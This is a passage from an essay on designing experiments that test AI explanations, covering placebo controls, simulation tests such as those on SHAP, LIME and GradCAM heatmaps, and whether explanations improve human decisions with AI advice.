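None of these groups shows whether people benefit from the information in an explanation or from its mere presence. Extra text or an extra picture may make people slow down, take the task more seriously or trust the AI more. A placebo explanation looks the same but carries no information about the model. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people often accepted a small inconvenience when given a reason that carried no information.

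A placebo explanation can be a true statement that adds no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with an AI assistant that recommended moves. The placebo group read "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew from the recommendation. The other group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which they could use in later puzzles.

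Another option is a comparison group that sees explanations in the same format but with random content. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model's predictions. Some people saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's prediction, and others saw the same number of random words highlighted. People followed the prediction 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones. They followed it significantly more often with random highlights than with no highlights.

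Researchers can also use a genuine explanation of a different case as a placebo, since it matches the correct explanation in length, vocabulary and fluency. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used this placebo with written explanations of energy forecasts. It raised readers' confidence much as the correct explanation did, but the readers were language models, so the result is only weak evidence about people.

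These placebos are not interchangeable. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue that random, misleading or false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline. They don't explain why, but one danger is that if a placebo misleads people, the real explanation can outperform it simply by doing no harm. An empty text avoids this problem, though participants may notice that it is empty and stop reading.

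The safest design has both a placebo group and a group without explanations. In the same paper, Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. After a practice round with informative explanations, placebo explanations or none, everyone took a test without help. The average error was 2.52 years in the informative group, 2.87 in the group without explanations, and 3.05 in the placebo group. The informative group clearly did better than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but the evidence that it did better than the group without explanations was weaker (p = 0.07). It did better than both groups on a second measure, the bonus participants earned for accuracy.

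Which comparison matters more depends on the claim. An agency deciding whether to add explanations to its website needs to know if people do better with them than without. A researcher who claims that the explanations work because of what they reveal also has to show that they work better than a placebo.

A heatmap that ignores the model is a partial placebo, because it contains no information about the classifier but may still help by highlighting the main object. Nguyen and colleagues included one from a separate network that marks the most eye-catching thing in a photo. On general photos, GradCAM users scored half a point higher than people shown this heatmap, and on dog breeds they scored about a point lower. The comparison is not quite neutral, because people with the model-free heatmap tended to reject more labels. About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label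 would have given a score of about 67%.

### A placebo test with 796 workers

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo on a larger scale. They recruited 796 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each worker saw ten Airbnb listings, each with the prices predicted by two models and how far each prediction was from the real price. A bar chart for each model ranked the features that most affected its predictions, such as the number of bedrooms. The worker had to choose which model would be more accurate on new listings.

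To make sure there was a right answer, the team trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York. The Los Angeles model had looked better on data from its own city but did worse in New York, so the New York model was always the correct choice.

The bars came from one of four sources. The first two were ridge and lasso, linear models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, so their bars showed the weights. The third was SHAP, a feature attribution method for models too complex to read directly. It divides a prediction f(x) into a baseline φ₀ and a share for each feature, φ₁ to φₙ, so that f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ. The fourth, used in the placebo group, was random bar lengths.

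The team also varied the data. The dense version had 19 numeric features with a value for every listing. The sparse version had eight more, most of them categories such as the type of room. Each worker saw only one source of bars and one version of the data. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Data | Random bars (placebo) | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 52.6 |
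| Sparse | 60.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Both | 54.8 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 61.6 |

SHAP users were right 61.6% of the time when choosing between two models, compared with 54.8% for workers given a placebo of meaningless bars, a gain of 6.8 points. Measured against the 50% expected from guessing, the gain would appear to be 11.6 points, but workers with the placebo achieved 4.8 of those points, or about two-fifths. For lasso, the choice of comparison decides whether there is a gain at all, since 54.2% is 4.2 points above 50% but 0.6 points below the placebo. Ridge was 0.9 points above 50% and 3.9 points below the placebo.

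The overall figures also don't show that the ranking of the methods reversed between dense and sparse data. On dense data, ridge did best, followed by lasso and then SHAP, and all three beat the placebo by between 3 and 6 points. On sparse data, SHAP beat the placebo by 9.3 points, while lasso scored 5.9 points below it and ridge 13.5 points below. A team that had tested only sparse data would have recommended SHAP and warned against ridge, even though ridge did slightly better than SHAP on dense data.

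Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo users, who saw random bars, could do better than chance because they simply chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned that this model would not always be the more accurate one. That shortcut gave the right answer for 5 of the 10 dense listings and 6 of the 10 sparse ones, and the placebo users scored 49.5% and 60.2%.

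Dinu and colleagues say this explanation is speculative and needs its own experiment. The match is very close, but the explanation would require nearly every placebo user to take the shortcut on the sparse data, because anyone who guessed would pull the average back towards 50%. If it is right, a single listing out of ten raised the placebo score by about ten points. Even if it is wrong, the placebo group's scores showed that 50% was the wrong baseline for the sparse data, which could not have been learned without that group.

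The evidence that SHAP beat the other two explainers is weaker than the evidence that it beat the assumed 50%, because the explainers were also tested on different pairs of models. On sparse data, the two models behind the SHAP charts had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 in New York, while the lasso and ridge pairs each scored 0.61 and 0.46. SHAP users were choosing between a decent model and a poor one, which may have been easier. On dense data, the ridge pair scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither model was clearly better. A cleaner test would keep the two models, their predictions and their errors the same for everyone and change only the bars in the charts.

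Dinu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives each worker an ability α and each listing an easiness β:

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β + Xθ))

Here Xθ stands for everything else, including the source of the bars, the type of data and the worker's education. Differences in how easy the listings were outweighed nearly every other factor, including the explainer. The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, made no detectable difference, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people predict a model's output more easily when it has fewer features. The study used only ten listings for each type of data, so a different selection might well have produced different rankings. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether novices could pick the better of two models from ranked features.

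### Other differences between groups

Prior knowledge can hide the effect of an explanation even when random assignment has spread it evenly across the groups, because people who already know the answer don't benefit from the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each image whether they knew the category, and estimated that this knowledge made a difference of about 1–6% in accuracy, which is as large as most of the differences between their groups.

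Dinu and colleagues chose rental prices to limit differences in participants' expertise. After their chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues moved to Social Security, a subject in which very few participants considered themselves experts. Baer and colleagues designed a task in which neither knowledge of the subject nor visual intuition could help, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

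These remedies make an effect easier to detect, but they may also change it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, seeing similar training photos improved people's performance on general photos but worsened it on dog breeds, which most lay people can't tell apart. If the intended users are vets, a test on people who know nothing about dogs may give the wrong answer.

The order of the items could also matter, because people who see an AI fail early may distrust it afterwards. Earlier studies had conflicting results. In 2020, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found no order effect between sessions, though they relied on questionnaires. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues found that early errors made people underestimate an AI and early successes made them rely on it too much, but their participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the AI.

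In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photos in which a fictitious model had drawn a box around a face to explain its decision, and they had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people in three groups saw the same 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall in every group. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

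The order had little effect. People in all three groups placed their boxes about equally well. The clearest difference was for wrong boxes on difficult images, where the participant's box overlapped with the model's by an average of 19% for people who saw most of the errors early and 24% for the others. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and were falsely told that the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session did not detectably affect how much they agreed with it in the second.

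The remedies are easy enough to use anyway. Pesenti and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of items within a session, and using different people for each session if effects between sessions are a concern. Order matters more when the same people try several kinds of explanation, as in the study by Röber and colleagues, because they carry what they learn about the model from one kind to the next. A researcher can vary the sequence from person to person so that no one kind of explanation always benefits from coming last.

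In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve each puzzle three times in a fixed order: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the answer, and 48.8% with the explanation. The explanation may have added nothing, or people who had already answered twice may have been unwilling to change their minds again. Each group in the 100-person experiment answered only once, which avoids this problem, and that experiment also found no detectable benefit.

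That larger experiment had a different flaw, because the AI varied between groups. One model supplied the answers shown with written explanations, another supplied those shown with heatmaps and probabilities, and the answer-only group saw a mixture. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every group, but that doesn't correct for the possibility that one model's mistakes are easier to spot than another's.

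Small differences in the interface can matter as much as the explanation. In the experiment on fake reviews, people who saw only the model's verdict were right 61.9% of the time. Real highlights raised this to 72.5%, but a sentence saying that the model was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6% without any highlights. Even falsely telling people that the model was only 50% accurate improved on the verdict alone. If a team shows such a sentence only with its new explanation, the sentence could account for the whole result. Lai and Tan therefore left it out for the groups that saw explanations, and Dinu and colleagues drew all their explanations in the same bar chart format.

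### Choosing a rival that could win

Researchers usually choose their own comparison group, and they have an interest in choosing one that their method will beat. Some comparisons are blatantly unfair, such as the badly written alternatives that Suh and colleagues came across, but others are harder to spot. People who see an AI's answer with an explanation may outperform unaided people, even though the answer alone would have produced the same gain. Similarly, a new heatmap may beat an old one when neither beats a confidence score.

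A better rule is to compare an explanation with whatever its users would otherwise have, and with the simplest alternative that might work. Nguyen and colleagues' three training photos are an example of a simple alternative. Finding similar images is an old technique, yet on general photos it beat GradCAM by 3.5 points. The alternative also needs as much care as the new method, including clear instructions and a pilot test, since people may do badly with it only because nobody explained how to read it.

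The ranking of ridge, lasso and SHAP reversed between two versions of the same Airbnb listings, so a team could favor any of several explainers by choosing its dataset after a pilot study. The team should therefore name both the rival explainer and the dataset before the main experiment, or test on more than one dataset and report all the results.

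## Testing whether people can predict the model

If an explanation shows people how a model works, they should be able to predict what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim based two of their simplified tasks, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, on this idea. Both suit falsifiable experiments because researchers can check participants' answers against the model's actual output, without having to judge whether a participant's account of the model sounds insightful.

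### How the two tasks work

In a forward simulation test of the bank's loan model, a participant starts with training trials. Each one shows her an application and the model's decision, along with an explanation of that decision if she is in the explanation group. She then sees new applications in the test trials and predicts the model's decisions, which the experimenter hides. Her score is the share of her predictions that match the model's decisions, whether or not those decisions were right, so if the model refuses an excellent customer, "refuse" is the correct prediction.

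The control group studies the same applications and decisions without explanations, then takes the same test. If the control group predicts 60% of the decisions correctly and the explanation group predicts 68%, the explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees one application and the model's decision on it, with or without an explanation. The experimenter then changes the application, for example by lowering the income by €5,000, and asks the participant to predict the new decision. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a paper on language models, uses this version. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, participants make the change themselves, as they do in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). Participants in that study change an input x to x′ and succeed if the model f gives a different output, f(x′) ≠ f(x).

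Forward and counterfactual simulation require different knowledge. The explanation "Refused because the income is below €40,000" should help people a great deal in predicting the model's decision on the same application with a higher income. It may not help at all with the next applicant, whom the model refuses for another reason. Forward simulation therefore favors explanations that teach general rules, while counterfactual simulation favors those that describe what matters in a single case.

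### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In the original form of forward simulation, people see an explanation of the same case they have to predict. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that this often makes the task trivial. For example, LIME, a popular method, fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around one input. Its printout includes the predicted probability, so people can read the model's answer there instead of working it out. An explanation containing only the model's answer would let people predict perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

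An explanation can reveal the model's answer even after the answer itself has been removed. If a film review comes with "funny" and "moment" marked as strongly positive, the model's answer is easy to guess. It is safer to show explanations only for the training cases or, in counterfactual simulation, only for the original input. This makes participants rely more on memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned. In a later experiment, people could look back at the training examples during the test.

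As with the bird photos, participants can sometimes predict the model just by knowing the true answer. Hase and Bansal therefore chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions for each class, so that a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50%. For the counterfactual test, they chose changes that altered the model's prediction about half the time, so a participant who always assumed the prediction would stay the same would also score about 50%. They also required a prediction for every case, because if participants could skip the hard ones, an explanation that covered only a few easy cases would look excellent.

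### Examples teach more than explanations

In an early test of this kind, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to make predictions about a model that answers questions about photos. They predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or which of its 1,000 possible answers it would give. Each worker got a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 photos, 50 for training and 50 for the test. In the second task, many of the photos had no umbrella, but the model still gave an answer.

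Workers who saw the model's real answer after each training photo later predicted 51.11% of its answers, compared with 21.27% for workers without this feedback. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43%, so the workers with feedback had learned more than its most common answers. Other workers got the feedback plus one of three explanations: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers removed), maps of the image regions and words it weighted most, or a GradCAM heatmap. None of these significantly improved on feedback alone, and some groups did slightly worse. But only 14 people tried each kind of explanation on each task, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

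The same experiment shows why the test trials have to differ from the training trials: scoring the training trials would have led a researcher to recommend the worse method. Some workers trained on groups of photos for which the model had given the same answer. They guessed that answer 68.7% of the time during training, compared with 49.3% for workers who trained on single photos. When tested on single photos, the workers who had trained on groups guessed the model's answer only 41.6% of the time.

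Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from saliency maps. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether an image classifier would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For every photo they saw 12 similar examples with the classifier's results, including some of its mistakes. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, though never of the test photo. Separately, half saw the classifier's scores for the examples. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The scores made no significant difference.

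People were bad at predicting the classifier's mistakes. They predicted 79.4% of the cases where it correctly found an animal, but only 36.7% of those where it missed one and 46.9% of those where it reported one that wasn't there.

The choice of photos makes the 5.6-point gain hard to interpret. Six photos were correct detections, four were misses and four were false alarms. There were no photos in which the classifier correctly reported that the animal was absent. The classifier therefore reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, well above either group. If the maps made people slightly more likely to answer "yes", their scores would have risen even if they had learned nothing about the classifier.

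### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal balanced their items to avoid this kind of problem. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions. All the students had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000.

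Each student worked with one of five explanation methods. LIME lists the features with the most weight near the input. Anchor gives a rule, such as "contains the word *bittersweet*", and inputs that satisfy the rule nearly always get the same prediction. The prototype method shows the most similar training example. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would flip the prediction. The composite method combines the other four.

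In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, and only the second included explanations of the original inputs. The table gives the change in accuracy between rounds, in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two split the same predictions in different ways.

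| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results with an asterisk were significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032). Even these are weak evidence, because twenty comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance if no method worked. The 95% confidence intervals extend 8 to 13 points either side of each figure, so most of the other methods could still provide a useful gain. Students' ratings of the explanations did not detectably predict whether they got the counterfactual cases right.

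One failure shows that an explanation can be accurate but useless for the task. The model classified "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive. In the changed review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The rule no longer applied, so students couldn't use it to predict that the model would classify the changed review as negative.

Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the second round must come from the explanations. Even a significant gain would not establish this, because the students had also studied the examples twice and seen the test cases before. A control group that did both rounds without explanations would have measured the effect of repetition.

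### Predicting a model well and using it badly

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked what people gain from being able to predict a model. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, using a model that priced New York apartments. Its simplest form was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

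The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw either this model or one with eight features, with the formula visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. The team chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so on typical apartments only the presentation differed. Participants with a model predicted its price, saw the price it gave, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The simulation error is |m − u|, where m is the model's price and u is the participant's prediction of it.

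People who saw the two-feature formula had by far the smallest simulation error (p < 0.001), as expected, because they could calculate the model's prediction from the formula. People who saw the eight-feature formula predicted the model worst, even worse than those who saw no formula.

Predicting the model better did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people with the two-feature formula followed the model's price no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.5). On average, people would have done better by following the model's price. The team also tested an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula overpriced at about $1.5 million. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

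A second experiment with lower prices gave the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. The fourth tested whether the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. When a message pointed out the layout, the difference between visible and hidden formulas disappeared, which supports that explanation.

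### Six heatmap methods, three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough simulation test of heatmaps, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and based their main results on the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each condition in each of three scenarios. Each participant was in only one condition, which avoids the repetition in Hase and Bansal's design.

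In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for seven new images. While studying, six groups saw heatmaps from different methods, a baseline group saw none, and a placebo group saw heatmaps of the visually striking parts of each image, made without the model. No group saw heatmaps when making predictions. The team withheld the true labels throughout, reasoning that a person learning to predict the model doesn't need them.

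They scored usefulness as a ratio:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on K images with heatmaps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on the same images without them. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. In the first scenario, people with GradCAM predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the model's answers in the three cycles, while the baseline group predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The overall score is the area under the curve of the ratios, 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which here is about their average, 1.34.

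The first scenario used a model that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The third used photos of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The model had misclassified half of these photos.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
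|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a significant improvement over the baseline, in which participants saw no heatmap. Only SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, has an asterisk in two columns. GradCAM was easily the best method for huskies and wolves but had the lowest score for foxes. The plain gradient helped little with huskies and wolves but tied for best on leaves. No method beat the baseline on foxes.

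The columns are not directly comparable, because each ratio depends on how well people do without help. The baseline group already predicted about 75% of the answers on leaves, so the highest possible score there was about 1.33, compared with about 1.63 on huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues conclude from the placebo group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That group did worse than the baseline in two scenarios, but slightly better on leaves.

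They then checked whether a standard faithfulness score would have predicted these results. The score, called Deletion, measures how fast the model's confidence falls as the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest are blanked out. It correlated only weakly with usefulness, and if anything negatively, with some of the least useful methods scoring among the most faithful. The score also did not explain why heatmaps failed on foxes.

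This is a serious problem for developers who choose between methods by their Deletion scores, but it is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself doesn't matter. The comparison covers only six methods in three scenarios. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that such scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, which can favor methods that use the same replacement internally. Baer and colleagues set the correctness of their heatmaps directly and found that people predicted worse when correctness dropped far enough.

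Colin and colleagues explain the fox result by arguing that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which property of that part matters. A viewer who sees the snow highlighted has learned the rule, but one who sees a fox's ear highlighted still doesn't know whether the model uses its shape, size or color. Their finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this. I find this explanation plausible, but the ImageNet result rests on one pair of fox classes, and a fair test would need many more pairs.

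### Two studies from 2026

More recent experiments test explanations that language models write about their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 student volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict the model's answer to a variation of the question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?". In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

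The human results do not support the abstract's claim that explanations consistently improve accuracy. Accuracy rose by 6 points on variations that added background facts, did not change on those written by the language model Llama, and fell by 2 points on those written by GPT-3.5. With 100 questions of each of seven types, the overall gain of about 2 points amounts to about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700. Even if all the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from roughly −3 to +7 points. Reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points would take roughly 9,000 predictions per phase. Hong and Roth report no significance test for the gain and acknowledge that their sample is too small to detect small effects.

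Practice could account for the whole gain in accuracy and some of the confidence, because explanations always came in the second phase and no group did that phase without them. The instructions may also have added to participants' confidence, since they described the explanation as covering the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", when it concerned the original one.

Still, confidence that rises this much faster than accuracy is a warning sign. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations can mislead AI readers too. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), confident but often wrong explanations made strong language models worse at predicting another model.

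The study of interval counterfactuals by Röber and colleagues has a better design, but its main result is not about predicting the model. According to the methods section, the team randomly assigned each of the 236 participants to one kind of explanation, or to none, for the whole experiment, so nobody could carry lessons over from one kind to another. The abstract, however, calls the experiment within-subjects, which would mean that each person tried every kind.

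In the first of three blocks, participants saw a house, the AI's predicted price and their group's explanation, and estimated the true price. People with intervals made significantly smaller errors than people without explanations (p < 0.05), while people with single-point counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues describe this as better understanding of the model. But people generally did better when they relied on the AI than when they relied on themselves, so the interval group may just have kept their estimates closer to the AI's price.

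The second block was a real forward simulation test. Participants predicted the AI's prices for 20 new houses without seeing those prices or any explanation. The groups did not differ significantly. Everyone did the blocks in the same order, which can't favor one group, but the control group had already seen 20 of the AI's prices before the second block and may have caught up.

The evidence that intervals are better than single points is also weak. Intervals beat the control group and single points narrowly failed to, but this does not test the difference between them, and the team found no significant differences among the three kinds of explanation. With about 59 people per group, a small difference would have been hard to detect. The paper mentions a power analysis but does not give the effect it assumed or the sample size it recommended.

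### Does predicting a model mean understanding it?

Colin and colleagues treat understanding a model as nearly the same thing as being able to predict it. They say we understand the rules a model uses if we can apply them to predict its output correctly. A great advantage of this test is that people can't pass it just by feeling that they understand the model. But it faces objections from both sides.

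People can predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose a participant in the husky experiment decides that the model labels a photo "wolf" whenever it was taken in winter. She will do very well on snowy photos, and her score will not distinguish her from someone who has noticed the snow. Some of the workers in the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues learned that the model nearly always answers "no" to "Is it raining?", so they could predict its answers without knowing why it gives them. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models standing in for participants can often score well even more easily, by solving the model's task themselves.

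Experimenters can fix this by choosing test cases where the right and wrong reasons lead to different predictions. A winter photo without snow would expose the participant's mistake. Counterfactual simulation works well here because the experimenter can remove the snow and leave everything else alone. Asking people for their reasons also helps, although they may only be repeating the explanation.

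How much a wrong reason matters depends on the user. Someone who relies on the photo model every day needs only to know that it outputs "no" for rain, but an engineer who has to fix it also needs to know why.

The opposite objection is that people may understand something the task doesn't measure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, read their own formula, saw that it put far too much value on bathrooms, and invented an apartment it would overprice. Their measure of simulation error on ten ordinary apartments would not have detected this insight. Similarly, the lawyer checking the bank's model for age discrimination may learn that it penalizes the young without being able to predict a single decision. Or a participant may understand an eight-feature formula but predict its output poorly because they are bad at mental arithmetic.

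The experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues may contain another example. When asked what the classifier was sensitive to, people with saliency maps mostly named features a map can highlight, such as legs or outlines. These made up 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. Yet people with maps were only slightly better at predicting the classifier. They may have learned which features mattered but not how much. Or they may have learned only what the maps highlighted, since the researchers did not check whether the classifier depended on the features people named.

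I think the second objection limits what a failed test can refute, but authors still need to test their claims. If the claim is that heatmaps help people predict a classifier's outputs, a well-powered simulation test that finds no gain is direct evidence against it. An author who means another kind of understanding can name a task that requires it, such as finding inputs on which the model fails, and compare how well people do it with and without the explanation. If no task would show a difference, the claim is no more falsifiable than "the note helps officers understand the model".

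## Testing whether people decide or perform better

People can learn to predict a model's outputs without using the model any better, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in an experiment on apartment prices. A hospital or bank that buys an explanation tool mostly cares about decisions. Researchers can measure those directly by recording whether people catch the model's mistakes, decide well with its advice, find a fault in it, or become more skilled after studying it.

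### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

If an explanation exposes a model's mistakes, people who see the explanation should believe the model's correct outputs more often than its incorrect ones. The claim fails if they believe both about equally often.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of this kind, each with 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared GradCAM heatmaps with three networks designed to be readable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the photo. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photo to patches from training photos, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree.

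In the agreement task, a worker saw a photo of a bird with the explanation for one prediction, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four different species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. Kim and colleagues hid the species names in both tasks to stop people relying on what they knew about birds. The results, in percent, were:

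| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct option picked when the model was right | Correct option picked when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | not tested |

With GradCAM, workers believed 67.2% of the wrong predictions, only 5 points less than the share of right predictions they believed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but people who are unsure may simply assume that an AI is right. No group rated predictions without an explanation, so the agreement task can't measure how much of the belief in wrong predictions was caused by the explanations.

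The distinction task removes this problem, because assuming that the AI is right doesn't help anyone choose among four options. Workers shown GradCAM heatmaps did well on it when the model was right, but no better than guessing when it was wrong. In 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong, they could still tell which of the four species it had chosen. The heatmaps revealed the model's choice, which a forward simulation test would count as a success, but not whether that choice was wrong.

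Kim and colleagues compared the scores with chance because people without species names or explanations could only have guessed. This comparison is reasonable, but it tests only whether an explanation contains information that people can use. Someone using a bird app also sees the name "cardinal" and may know that cardinals are red. To find out whether a heatmap helps beyond the name and such knowledge, researchers would have to show everyone the name and only half of them the heatmap.

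### Deciding with the model's advice

The natural way to test the claim that explanations improve decisions is to compare people who get the model's advice and an explanation with people who get only the advice. The claim fails if the first group doesn't make better decisions.

Even a clear gain can mislead when the AI is much better at the task than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies that reported gains from explanations, including Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. In that experiment, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's answers would have raised their score, whether or not it helped them spot mistakes.

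Bansal and colleagues looked for complementary performance, in which a person with an AI does better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions. On the reviews, workers earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

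The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, explanations of its two leading answers, or a display that added the second explanation only when the AI was unsure. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the law questions. On beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. No kind of explanation made workers significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

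These averages conceal two opposite effects. Overreliance is the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. For a yes-or-no task,

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that people accept, and w is overreliance. Take an AI with a = 0.84, and suppose an explanation raises r from 0.94 to 0.96 and w from 0.40 to 0.50. Accuracy stays at 88.6%, although people now accept half of the AI's mistakes instead of two-fifths.

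Bansal and colleagues found this pattern on beer reviews and law questions, where explaining the AI's answer helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes unaided and learned to rely on it less. Researchers should therefore report r and w separately, especially if the AI will later be used on cases where it errs more often.

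The lack of an overall gain extends beyond this experiment. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, and the meta-analysis found no significant improvement in decisions from them.

### An explanation that makes checking easy

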